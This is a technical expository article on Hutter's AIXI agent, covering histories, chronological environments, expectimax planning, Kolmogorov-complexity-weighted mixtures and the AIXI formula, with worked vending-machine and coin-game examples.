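# The AIXI agent: planning by expectimax over a mixture of all computable environments

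## Agents, environments and histories

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that no computer can run exactly. The agent acts in an unknown world, receives observations and numerical rewards, and chooses each action to maximize its expected total reward. It treats every environment that a computer program could produce as possible, and initially gives more weight to simpler ones.

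Marcus Hutter proposed the agent in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He called it the "AIξ model", after the Greek letter xi that stands for the agent's beliefs, and called rewards "credits". His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) treats AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs, as exhaustive search of the game tree is for chess programs. (Springer released the hardback in October 2004, so papers cite the book under either year.) *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents the theory at undergraduate level and adds later results, including approximations that can be run. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its fourteen authors, places the theory at the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

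Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, wrote that the "AI problem has not yet been well defined" and suggested AIXI as the missing definition. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, because a program could search every line of play, but it would not do the same for driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has written down exactly what the problem is. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the target as a system with general intelligence, able to solve a wide range of problems that people regard as needing a human mind. The 2003 paper refers to "formally" solving the problem of unknown goal and environment, and a footnote defines a formal solution as a rigorous definition that picks out the solution uniquely. Such a definition can be precise and still capture the wrong thing, so its parts should be examined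 separately.

### The interaction cycle

Time runs in cycles, t = 1, 2, ..., m, where m is the agent's lifetime. In cycle t, the agent outputs an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t = o_t r_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a real-valued reward r_t.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a robot as an example of an agent. Its actions move motors and send data packets over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Leike points out that the robot's electronics already run at discrete frequencies, so dividing its interaction with the environment into discrete cycles is less artificial than it looks.

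The history is the full record a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 ... a_t e_t. The notation a_{1:t} stands for the actions in cycles 1 to t, e_{1:t} for the percepts in those cycles, e_{<t} for the percepts before cycle t, and h_{<t} for the history before cycle t.

A policy π gives an action for every possible history, including those that never occur. It may randomise, in which case π(a_t | h_{<t}) is the probability of action a_t after history h_{<t}. An environment gives the probability ν(e_t | h_{<t} a_t) of each possible next percept e_t, given the history and the latest action. Here ν denotes any candidate environment and μ the true one.

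This setup assumes very little about the world. The next percept may depend on something that happened a million cycles ago, so there is no equivalent of the compact "state" that most work in reinforcement learning relies on. The agent may observe only part of the environment, and the environment may contain traps, which are situations the agent can never recover from.

### A vending machine with two buttons

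Take a vending machine with two buttons, V for vend and C for clear. Pressing V drops a chocolate bar with probability 3/4. Otherwise the bar jams, and V does nothing while the bar is stuck. Pressing C during a jam frees the bar with probability 1/2. With no jam, C does nothing. The agent observes either "bar" or "nothing", and the reward is 1 for a bar and 0 for nothing.

Suppose the agent presses V, V and C, and gets a bar, then nothing, then a bar.

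| Cycle | Action | Percept | Probability, given the history and the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | bar, reward 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | V | nothing, reward 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | C | bar, reward 1 | 1/2 |

The history is V (bar, 1) V (nothing, 0) C (bar, 1). The 1/2 in the last row depends on the past: had the second press delivered a bar, C would have produced nothing for certain. Multiplying the three numbers gives the probability of these percepts for these button presses, 3/4 · 1/4 · 1/2 = 3/32. The general formula has the same shape:

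ν(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) = ν(e_1 | a_1) · ν(e_2 | a_1 e_1 a_2) · ... · ν(e_t | h_{<t} a_t)

The left side is the probability that ν produces the percepts e_{1:t} when the agent takes the actions a_{1:t}. The one-step probability ν(e_t | h_{<t} a_t) equals ν(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) divided by ν(e_{<t} || a_{<t}). In the example, the one-step probability in the third cycle is 3/32 divided by 3/16, which is 1/2.

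The agent chooses actions by their expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards, each weighted by its probability. The expected reward of a first press on V is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 3/4.

### Why actions are inputs

The double bar separates the percepts the environment produces from the actions it receives. If the presses are V, V, C, five percept sequences are possible. The machine delivers two bars and then nothing with probability 9/16. A bar, then a jam, then a successful clearance has probability 3/32, as does the same sequence with a failed clearance. In the other two sequences, the machine jams on the first press, the second press has no effect, and the clearance either works or fails. Each of these has probability 1/8. The five probabilities sum to 1.

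They would also sum to 1 for V, V, V, or for any other of the eight possible sequences of presses. Adding up ν over all three-cycle histories therefore gives 8, so ν is not a probability distribution over histories. Hutter's book calls these objects "conditional". Leike prefers "contextual", because "conditional" suggests that ν is derived from a joint distribution over actions and percepts. No such distribution exists, because the environment doesn't specify how likely the agent is to press V.

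A distribution over whole histories appears only once a policy supplies the missing half. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write it as a product of two factors:

ν^π(h_{1:t}) = π(a_{1:t} || e_{<t}) · ν(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t})

An agent that tosses a fair coin before each press chooses V, V, C with probability 1/8, so the example history has probability 1/8 · 3/32 = 3/256. Another agent always presses V until nothing comes out, and then presses C until the bar falls. Given the percepts in the example, it chooses V, V, C with probability 1, so the history has probability 3/32.

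The notation alone would allow e_2 to depend on a_3, because all the actions appear to the right of the double bar. Hutter rules this out by requiring environments to be chronological, which means that percepts never depend on later actions. Formally, summing ν(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) over all values of the last percept e_t must give ν(e_{<t} || a_{<t}), whatever the last action was. In the example, the first two percepts have probability 3/16. A third action of C splits this into 3/32 for each of two possible percepts, while V leaves it at 3/16 because a jammed machine is certain to return nothing. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, allow the sum to be less than ν(e_{<t} || a_{<t}), so that environments can stop.

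The environment takes actions as input rather than predicting them, partly because of planning. An agent that compares V with C needs a prediction for each, including the one it will reject, and a function that accepts any action sequence can supply both.

Taking actions as given also affects learning. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to the machine above and 1/2 to a second machine, in which V drops a bar with probability only 1/4. It presses V and gets a bar. The weight on the first machine rises to (1/2 · 3/4) / (1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/4) = 3/4. The press itself doesn't change the weights, because both hypotheses take it as given. If the hypotheses also predicted presses, and the first gave V probability 9/10 while the second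 gave it 1/10, the weight on the first machine would rise to 27/28, and most of that change would come from the agent observing its own action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a variant of AIXI that does update on its own actions in this way.

Their paper also describes an environment in which each percept repeats the agent's action. A program that receives the actions as input only has to copy them, so this environment is about as simple as an environment can be. Without the input convention, the program would have to model the whole history, including the agent's actions, and no program can compute AIXI's choices in general.

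A drawback of this convention is that it puts the agent outside the world, so that it can influence the world only through actions and be influenced only through percepts. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen and does not think the game is simulating the player. Leike considers this separation accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but often false for real-world agents, whose computations are physical events inside the environment they act on.

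### Programs and their length

AIXI's hypotheses are environments that a program can produce, so the definition needs an exact notion of program. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, consisting of a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Hutter models the agent and a deterministic environment as two Turing machines joined by two shared tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes a percept on the other tape, which the agent then reads. Each machine also has a private work tape. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it, so the arrangement is chronological by construction.

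Random environments need no separate treatment, because each is equivalent to a probability distribution over deterministic ones. One could toss all the vending machine's coins before the first cycle and store the results inside it, which would fix its response to every sequence of actions. The probability ν(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) is the total probability of the deterministic machines that output e_{1:t} when given a_{1:t}. Hutter notes that these probabilities can mean either that the world is really random or that it is deterministic and the agent doesn't know which deterministic world it is in.

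A universal machine is a single Turing machine that can imitate every other one when it receives a suitable program as input. Once someone fixes a universal machine U, every program p is a string of bits with a length ℓ(p), and one can ask how short a description an object has. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

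A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical string of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. For an environment ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The vending machine would need only a few lines of code. AIXI gives more weight to simpler environments, meaning those with smaller K(ν).

Swapping U for another universal machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits that is the same for every object, which is why Hutter calls K nearly independent of the choice of U. No algorithm computes K. A search can approach K(x) from above by finding shorter programs for x, but in general it cannot establish that no shorter one exists.

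### Four finiteness assumptions

To avoid questions about whether sums converge and maxima exist, Hutter makes four assumptions:

- The set of percepts is finite.
- The set of actions is finite.
- Rewards are non-negative and bounded, so that 0 ≤ r_t ≤ r_max.
- The horizon m is finite.

Finite percepts and bounded rewards keep expectations well defined. A finite set of actions guarantees that a best action exists. A finite horizon avoids what Hutter calls technical and philosophical problems. Hutter assumes non-negative rewards because AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, needs them. According to Hutter, many theorems still hold without some or all of these assumptions, but an agent built on different ones may behave differently.

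The sets of actions and percepts are finite but can be very large. Hutter imagines an agent with a video camera for input and a screen for output, where a typical action and percept together take 2^16 bits. That allows 2^65536 possible pairs, while the agent lives for at most 2^32 cycles, or about four billion. It will therefore see only a tiny fraction of the possible percepts, and it cannot count on seeing any of them twice.

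Leike keeps the finite sets, reasoning that an agent takes in and gives out only a finite amount of information per cycle, and rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Instead of using Hutter's fixed horizon, Leike gives the reward in cycle t a discount weight γ_t and requires the weights to have a finite sum, so the agent can run forever while its total discounted reward stays finite.

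## Expectimax: planning when the environment is known

An agent that knows its environment exactly still has to plan, because each action affects which rewards are available later and chance decides part of the outcome. Hutter calls the agent that plans perfectly in this situation AIμ, after the true environment μ. AIXI plans the same way, with a different environment in place of μ.

### The value of a policy

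The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h_{<t}, is the expected sum of the rewards still to come:

V^π_ν(h_{<t}) = expected value of r_t + r_{t+1} + ... + r_m, given h_{<t}, when π supplies the actions and ν the percepts

In the vending machine example from the previous section, with two cycles left and no jam, a policy that presses V twice gets a bar from the first press with probability 3/4. The second press gives a bar only if neither press jams the machine, which has probability 9/16, so the policy's value is 3/4 + 9/16 = 21/16, or about 1.31. A better policy presses V, then presses V again after a bar but C after a jam. The switch to C adds an expected 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8 of a bar, so this policy has value 23/16, or about 1.44.

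The same number comes out one cycle at a time. If π chooses action a after history h, then

V^π_ν(h) = Σ_e ν(e | h a) [r + V^π_ν(h a e)]

where r is the reward inside the percept e, and h a e is the history one cycle later. For the better policy, this gives 3/4 · (1 + 3/4) + 1/4 · (0 + 1/2) = 23/16. If π randomises, the formula also averages over its possible actions.

### Working back from the last cycle

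The optimal value V*_ν(h) is the highest value that any policy achieves from h onwards. There is a shorter way to find it than evaluating every policy.

From h onwards, a policy consists of a next action a and a way of continuing after each percept e that might follow. The agent will receive only one of those percepts, so its plan for one of them places no limit on its plan for another. The best policy that begins with a therefore uses the best continuation after every percept, and its value is

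V*_ν(h a) = Σ_e ν(e | h a) [r + V*_ν(h a e)]

Kim and Lee write this quantity as Q*(h, a). The agent is free to choose a, so it takes the action with the highest value:

V*_ν(h) = max_a Σ_e ν(e | h a) [r + V*_ν(h a e)]

After cycle m there are no more rewards, so the value there is 0. The calculation starts from that value and works backwards to the present. Randomising between actions cannot improve the result, because the average of their values is never higher than the largest of them.

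In the vending machine, the only feature of the history that matters is whether a bar is stuck, which keeps the calculation short:

| Cycles left | Value with no jam | Best action | Value with a jam | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | V | 1/2 | C |
| 2 | 23/16 | V | 9/8 | C |
| 3 | 135/64 | V | 57/32 | C |

Each row uses only the row above it. The entry 9/8, for instance, is 1/2 · (1 + 3/4) + 1/2 · (0 + 1/2): the agent presses C and has one cycle left, in a machine that is now either clear or still jammed. A general environment need not have such a summary of the past, and then every history needs its own value. (A later section compares the recursion with the Bellman equations, its counterpart for environments that do have states.)

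### The formula written out

Substituting the recursion into itself until the last cycle gives the action of AIμ in one expression:

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + ... + r_m) · μ(e_{t:m} | h_{<t} a_{t:m})

The expression is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the probability that the environment returns the percepts e_t to e_m if the agent takes the actions a_t to a_m after the history h_{<t}. The bracket before it is the total reward contained in those percepts.

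The innermost sum, over e_m, averages over the possible last percepts. The maximum over a_m then picks the best last action, separately for every history that could precede it. The same two operations repeat for each earlier cycle. The leftmost operator is "argmax" rather than "max", so it returns the best action instead of its value. The agent carries out only this action, then receives a real percept and repeats the calculation from the longer history.

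The recursion adds each reward as it arrives, while the long formula multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability of the whole percept sequence. The results agree as long as the probabilities of the next percept always sum to 1. (They can differ in environments that may stop, which a later section covers.)

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, call the alternating maxima and sums the "expectimax operation". The technique is much older than AIXI, and Hutter finds it as a special case in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory. It resembles minimax, the standard way of searching a game like chess, except that it averages over possible replies instead of assuming that the opponent will always make the most damaging one. If the environment is an opponent who plays minimax, and μ describes that opponent correctly, AIμ plays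 minimax too.

### Why maximising and averaging must alternate

The maxima and sums must follow the order of events, because the agent chooses each action knowing the earlier percepts but not the later ones. A two-cycle game shows what goes wrong if the order is changed.

In the first cycle, the agent chooses "look" or "safe". Look gives a reward of 0 and reveals the result of a fair coin toss. Safe gives a reward of 0.6. In the second cycle, the agent names a side of the coin. If it chose look, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 for naming the other. If it chose safe, it gets 0.3 whichever side it names.

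Expectimax starts with the second cycle. If the agent has seen heads, naming heads gives a reward of 1 and naming tails gives 0, so the maximum is 1. The maximum is also 1 if the agent has seen tails. Look is worth 0 + 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1 = 1 and safe is worth 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the agent looks.

Now suppose that the agent has to fix both actions in advance, which moves both maxima to the front of the formula. "Look, then name heads" and "look, then name tails" are each right half the time, so each has value 0.5, and the agent now prefers safe. It treats the information from looking as worthless because it can't base its second action on what it sees.

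Moving the sums to the front causes the opposite error, because each action is then chosen as if the agent already knew the percept that follows it. Suppose the first cycle has a third option, a bet on the coin before the agent has seen it. The bet gives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and then reveals the coin. Either guess has an expected reward of 0.5. But if the calculation averages over the percept first and maximises over the guess inside that average, it selects heads when the coin is heads and tails when it is tails, which gives an expected reward of 1.

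In a known deterministic environment, the order of the maximizations and sums makes no difference because each sum has only one non-zero term. The agent can therefore choose its whole sequence of actions at the start and do just as well. Hutter remarks that assuming such an environment is unrealistic and "has trivialized everything".

The agent also has to plan far enough ahead. An agent that considers only the next reward compares 0 with 0.6 and chooses safe. Hutter's example is a series of chess games in which each cycle is one move and the only reward comes from winning. An agent that maximises only its next reward would play very badly, and Hutter thinks it would do so even if the rewards also depended on the number of pieces on the board.

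### Choosing a whole policy at once

Hutter's original definition of AIμ has no alternating maxima and sums. Instead, it averages over the deterministic environments that make up μ. If q is one of them and μ(q) its probability, then each policy π earns a definite total reward V^π_q in q, and AIμ is the policy with the highest average:

π* = argmax_π Σ_q μ(q) · V^π_q

Hutter calls this the functional form, because it treats policies and environments as functions. The nested formula is the iterative form. The coin game has two deterministic environments, one for each side of the coin, and each has probability 1/2.

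| Policy | Total if heads | Total if tails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then name the side shown | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look, then name heads | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Look, then name tails | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Look, then name the other side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, then name either side | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The best policy again starts with *look*. Partway through its life, the agent drops every q that would have produced percepts different from those it has received, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

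By Hutter's equivalence theorem, the functional and iterative forms always select the same actions, provided that μ(q) and μ(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) describe the same environment. He writes out the proof for an agent in the second cycle of a three-cycle life and says only the notation gets harder in the general case.

The proof first groups together the deterministic environments that would return the same percepts to a given policy. The policy earns the same rewards in every environment in a group, and the group's total probability is the probability of those percepts under μ. So the average over environments becomes an average over percept sequences, as in the iterative form.

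What remains is the maximum over policies. From the second cycle on, a policy amounts to an action a_2 and a function f that gives a third action for each possible percept e_2. If g(e_2, a_3) stands for the contribution that e_2 and a_3 make to the expected reward, then

max_f Σ_{e_2} g(e_2, f(e_2)) = Σ_{e_2} max_{a_3} g(e_2, a_3)

This holds because one can set f separately for each percept. The maximum over functions in front of the sum therefore becomes a maximum over single actions inside it, which gives the iterative formula. In the coin game, f is one of the four ways of responding to the coin after looking. The best of them is worth 1, which is half the value of the best response to heads plus half the value of the best response to tails. An agent that fixes its actions in advance can use only the two functions that ignore the coin, so its value is 0.5.

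Hutter uses the functional form to rank agents by intelligence and to construct the time-limited agent AIXItl, and prefers the iterative form for explicit calculations.

### Ties between actions

*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, notes that several actions may share the maximum value. In the coin game, for example, look and safe would both be worth 1 if safe gave a reward of 0.7 instead of 0.6.

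Strictly speaking, AIμ can refer to more than one policy. Hutter suggests taking whichever comes first in alphabetical order. Leike allows any rule for breaking ties, including a random choice, because the tied options all have the same value.

Detecting a tie is harder than breaking one. A computer can often calculate a value only to a chosen number of digits. Enough digits will show which of two different values is larger, but no number of digits can prove that two values are equal, because the next digit could always reveal a difference.

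Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIμ is limit computable, meaning that some program produces a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though nobody can tell in general when it has settled. An agent that accepts any policy within a small margin ε of the optimal value avoids the difficulty, and an ordinary program can compute its actions. The difficulty doesn't arise in the vending machine example either, since all its values are exact fractions.

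### The size of the tree

The calculation forms a tree that branches on each action and then on each percept. With |A| actions and |E| percepts, the tree has (|A| · |E|)^m paths from the first cycle to the last. For the vending machine, there are 4^m paths, which is about a million for ten cycles and about 10^18 for thirty. Hutter's agent with a camera and a screen, from the previous section, would face 2^65536 branches in a single cycle.

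Listing every policy takes far more work than searching the tree. Over ten cycles of the vending machine, a deterministic policy needs an action for each of the 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 possible sequences of earlier percepts. With two actions to choose from each time, there are 2^1023 policies, but only about a million paths in the tree.

Hutter shows that when an environment divides into independent episodes, such as separate games of chess, the best action depends only on the current episode. The agent can then stop its search at the end of that episode.

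Veness and colleagues consider the full calculation generally unacceptable for all but tiny horizons, so they replace it with sampling. Their method, ρUCT, simulates one possible future at a time. It draws each percept at random from the environment model, so it spends little time on unlikely ones. It favours simulated actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. When it reaches an unexplored history, it picks random actions until the horizon. It then uses the total reward to update its estimate for every history along the path.

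These estimates converge to the expectimax values. The agent can stop at any time and take the action with the highest current estimate, but after a limited number of simulations that action may be wrong. The 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues also uses this kind of sampling, called Monte Carlo tree search.

### What optimality means for AIμ

AIμ is optimal in the sense that no other policy has a higher expected total reward in μ. Hutter calls this "obvious by construction", since AIμ is defined to maximise this quantity.

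The claim is about average reward. Given a choice between a certain reward of 0.4 and a fair coin toss for a reward of 1 or 0, AIμ chooses the toss, and half the time it gets less than a more cautious agent would. The claim also depends on the rewards, which the definition takes as given.

According to Leike, a policy with the highest possible value at the start takes optimal actions after every history it can reach. If it acted suboptimally after one of these histories, a better continuation there would raise its value at the start. AIμ can therefore plan again in every cycle without losing value, as long as the final cycle m stays fixed.

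Nearly optimal policies don't have this property. Suppose a policy makes a mistake that lowers its value by 0.5, but only after a history with probability 1/100. At the start, the expected shortfall is only 0.005, so the policy counts as nearly optimal under a tolerance of 0.01. If that history occurs, the policy is 0.5 short of the best value from that point.

Hutter writes that there is "nothing remarkable" in this part of the theory, which restates standard decision theory for agents that remember their whole history. AIμ needs the true probabilities μ as an input, but in most problems they are unknown.

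## The universal mixture and the definition of AIXI

AIXI plans with the same expectimax formula as AIμ but doesn't need to know the true environment μ. It instead uses ξ, a weighted average of all the environments a program could produce. One can build ξ by adding up the weights of individual programs (the program form) or by averaging over probabilistic environments (the mixture form).

### Weighting programs by length

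A program q acts as a deterministic environment. The universal machine U receives q and the actions a_{1:t}, and outputs the percepts e_{1:t}. Hutter gives q the weight 2^(-ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight equals the probability of producing q by tossing a fair coin once for each bit.

U reads a program bit by bit, and ℓ(q) counts only the bits U has read by the time it outputs e_t. This means no program included is a prefix of another, so the total weight is at most 1.

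As an example, take an agent with two buttons, A and B, whose percepts consist only of a reward of 0 or 1. To keep the sums short, pretend that U has just three programs:

| Program | Length | Weight | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| q_1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | A gives 1, B gives 0 |
| q_2 | 5 bits | 1/32 | B gives 1, A gives 0 |
| q_3 | 5 bits | 1/32 | A gives 1 in the first cycle, B gives 1 in every later cycle |

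The agent presses A and gets a reward of 1. Program q_2 would have returned 0, so it drops out. The other two have a total weight of 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32, and this is the value of ξ for a reward of 1 after A. In general,

ξ(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) = Σ_{q : U(q, a_{1:t}) = e_{1:t}} 2^(-ℓ(q))

where the sum runs over all programs that turn the actions a_{1:t} into the percepts e_{1:t}.

With one cycle left, the agent gets a reward for pressing A under q_1, which has weight 1/8, and for pressing B under q_3, which has weight 1/32. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5/32, gives expected rewards of 4/5 for A and 1/5 for B, so the agent presses A. The two rules fit the past equally well, and the agent prefers A only because q_1 is two bits shorter.

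An environment usually has many programs, some of them padded with useless code. Hutter considers it unnecessary to replace each program's length in the exponent with K, the length of the shortest equivalent program, because the shortest program is already in the sum and has the largest weight.

Rewards are part of the percepts, so these weights also favour simple rules for assigning rewards. Genewein and colleagues accordingly describe the prior as covering environments and reward functions together.

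### How deterministic programs produce chance

The program form can represent the vending machine from the first section, even though the machine behaves randomly and programs are deterministic. Part of the program can serve as a record of coin tosses.

Let T be a piece of code, ℓ(T) bits long, that simulates the vending machine. Whenever V could drop a bar, T reads the next two bits of the program. The bits 00 mean a jam, and 01, 10 or 11 mean a bar. Whenever C could free a stuck bar, T reads one bit and frees the bar if the bit is 1.

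The example history was V (bar), V (nothing), C (bar). To produce it, the bits after T must be 01, 10 or 11 for the first press, 00 for the second and 1 for the third. Exactly three programs of this kind exist, each ℓ(T) + 5 bits long, and their total weight is

3 · 2^(-ℓ(T) - 5) = 2^(-ℓ(T)) · 3/32

The factor 3/32 is the probability that the vending machine assigns to this history. So the programs that begin with T together contribute the machine's probability multiplied by a weight that depends only on the length of T. T can also handle probabilities such as 1/3, which no fixed number of tosses can produce. It can read two bits, choose one outcome after 00 and the other after 01 or 10, and read two more bits after 11.

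Hutter states that every environment ν in AIXI's class has a suitable T whose length equals K(ν) up to a constant. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) gives a matching two-way result for sequences without actions. Apart from a technicality about the empty sequence, machines that turn coin tosses into output and never erase it generate exactly the distributions that a program can approximate from below.

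### Averaging over probabilistic environments

The mixture form starts from the probabilistic environments themselves:

ξ(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}), with w_ν = 2^(-K(ν))

The sum runs over all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. "Chronological" again means that percepts never depend on later actions. A semimeasure is a probability assignment whose continuations may sum to less than the whole:

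Σ_{e_t} ν(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) ≤ ν(e_{<t} || a_{<t})

A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below. Given an input x and a number k, the program outputs an estimate of the function's value at x. As k grows, the estimate never decreases and converges to the true value. The program need not indicate how close the estimate is.

For example, suppose a machine drops a bar with probability p, where p is the sum of 2^(-n) over every n for which the nth computer program eventually halts. One can run all programs side by side and raise the estimate of p by 2^(-n) when the nth program halts. But a program that is still running might halt later or run forever, so one can't compute upper bounds that converge to p.

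This machine also shows why the class contains semimeasures. If the probabilities of "bar" and "nothing" had to sum to 1, subtracting the rising estimates for "nothing" from 1 would give falling estimates for "bar". The rising and falling estimates for "bar" would converge on p from both sides, making p computable, which it is not. A lower semicomputable environment that drops a bar with probability p must therefore give "nothing" a probability less than 1 - p. More generally, if the probabilities of a lower semicomputable environment always sum to 1, the environment is computable.

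### Why the class is so wide

A diagonal argument shows that no program can list all and only the computable environments whose probabilities sum to 1. This makes it hard to average over them alone, although doing so would seem more natural.

Suppose that a program could produce such a list, ν_1, ν_2, ν_3 and so on. Giving weight 2^(-i) to the ith environment would produce a computable mixture. One could then write a new environment that calculates the mixture's prediction in every cycle and returns a percept to which the mixture gives a probability below 2/3. (If there are at least two possible percepts, one of them has a probability of at most 1/2, so an approximate calculation is enough to find one below 2/3.)

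This new environment is deterministic and computable, so it must be on the list, say at position j. The mixture then gives the environment's percepts a total probability of at least 2^(-j), however long the history becomes. But by construction this probability is below (2/3)^t after t cycles, so it eventually falls below 2^(-j), and this contradiction shows that the list cannot exist.

The argument does not apply to lower semicomputable semimeasures. A mixture of them can only be approximated from below, so no program can calculate its predictions and reliably do the opposite.

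Hutter's 2000 paper shows how to list all chronological semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. The procedure goes through every program that outputs rising estimates of some function of histories. It accepts new estimates only if they satisfy the inequality for chronological semimeasures, and otherwise keeps the old ones, so the result is always a chronological semimeasure. If the original program already approximates one, the procedure must leave it unchanged. Hutter ensures this by first multiplying the estimates at stage k by 1 - 1/k, which keeps them strictly below their limits so that they eventually pass the test.

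*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines K(ν) as the Kolmogorov complexity of ν's position in the list. Other positive weights are possible if they sum to at most 1 and a program can approximate them from below. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of weighting the ith environment by 1/(i(i+1)), so the first three weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12.

A program can list the environments and approximate their weights from below, so it can also approximate ξ from below. The mixture ξ therefore belongs to the class of environments it mixes.

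Dropping every term of the sum except one gives a further property, which Hutter says comes "for free":

ξ(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) ≥ 2^(-K(ν)) · ν(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t})

If the vending machine has a complexity of 300 bits, for instance, ξ assigns every history at least 2^(-300) times the probability that the machine assigns it. This factor is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the history grows. The next section explains how this lets AIXI learn.

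Leike and Hutter consider it a weak assumption that such a large class contains the true environment. But the class does exclude some environments of interest. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI agent lies outside the class, because AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable. In such an environment, the predictions of ξ need not converge to the truth.

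### How far the two forms agree

Hutter proves that the program form and the mixture form agree up to a constant factor. Both belong to the class and satisfy the last inequality, so each is at least some fraction of the other, and that fraction is the same for all histories. Leike and Hutter call the two definitions "equivalent, but not necessarily equal".

The relationship is closer for sequences without actions. According to *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), every program form is also a mixture with suitable weights, and every mixture of this kind is the program form for some universal machine. Choosing between the forms amounts to choosing a machine or a set of weights.

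A constant factor is harmless for many theorems, but it can change what the agent does. In the two-button example, the agent presses A because 1/8 is greater than 1/32. Suppose another version of ξ gives the same weight to the first history and eight times as much to the second. It agrees with the original up to a factor of 8, but the weights are now 1/8 and 1/4, so the agent presses B.

### Why Solomonoff's predictor is not enough

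The mixture ξ is modeled on a predictor that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The predictor assigns a sequence x the probability that a universal machine, fed coin tosses as input, outputs a string beginning with x. Solomonoff's machine receives no actions.

One could apply the predictor to an agent by writing the history as a single sequence, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on, and computing the probability of each percept given everything before it. Hutter wrote in 2003 that this was the only alternative definition of ξ he could not rule out.

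Solomonoff's predictor is a distribution over whole histories, except that its probabilities can sum to less than 1. The mixture ξ is not, because like every environment that takes actions as inputs, it assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions but not to the actions themselves.

If Solomonoff's predictor is applied to the whole history, it must also predict the agent's actions, although no program can compute AIXI's choices in general. This can also make its predictions of the percepts worse. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for the environment from the first section in which each percept repeats the agent's action. For some sequence of actions, the probability the predictor assigns to the correct next percept does not converge to one, and the probability it assigns to the percepts as a whole falls towards zero. By contrast, ξ always assigns them at least a fixed positive probability,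 because its sum includes the short program that copies the actions.

The proof uses adversarially chosen actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether an agent using this predictor would ever choose them. A later section covers such agents.

### The AIXI formula

Putting the program form of ξ into the expectimax formula gives the definition of AIXI:

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + ... + r_m) · Σ_{q : U(q, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^(-ℓ(q))

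| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t and m | The current cycle and the last cycle of the agent's life |
| a_{1:m} | All actions: those before cycle t are fixed by the history, and the rest are under consideration |
| e_{1:m} | All percepts: those before cycle t are fixed by the history, and the rest are possible futures |
| argmax_{a_t} | The action a_t that makes the expression after it as large as possible |
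| max_{a_k} | The highest value that any action in a later cycle k can achieve |
| Σ_{e_k} | A sum over every percept that could arrive in cycle k |
| r_t + ... + r_m | The total reward in the future percepts |
| U | The universal machine |
| q | A program for U |
| U(q, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m} | The condition that q turns all these actions into all these percepts |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| 2^(-ℓ(q)) | The weight of q |

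The condition on q covers the past as well as the future, so it excludes programs that contradict the history. The formula for AIμ uses the probability of the future percepts given the history. Getting the same quantity here would require dividing by ξ(e_{<t} || a_{<t}). Hutter omits this step because it divides every action's value by the same number, which doesn't change which action is best.

With the mixture form, the last sum becomes Σ_ν 2^(-K(ν)) · ν(e_{1:m} || a_{1:m}). Hutter also gives a version that chooses a whole policy at once. After the history h_{<t}, it selects the policy π with the highest value of

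Σ_q 2^(-ℓ(q)) · V^π_q(h_{<t})

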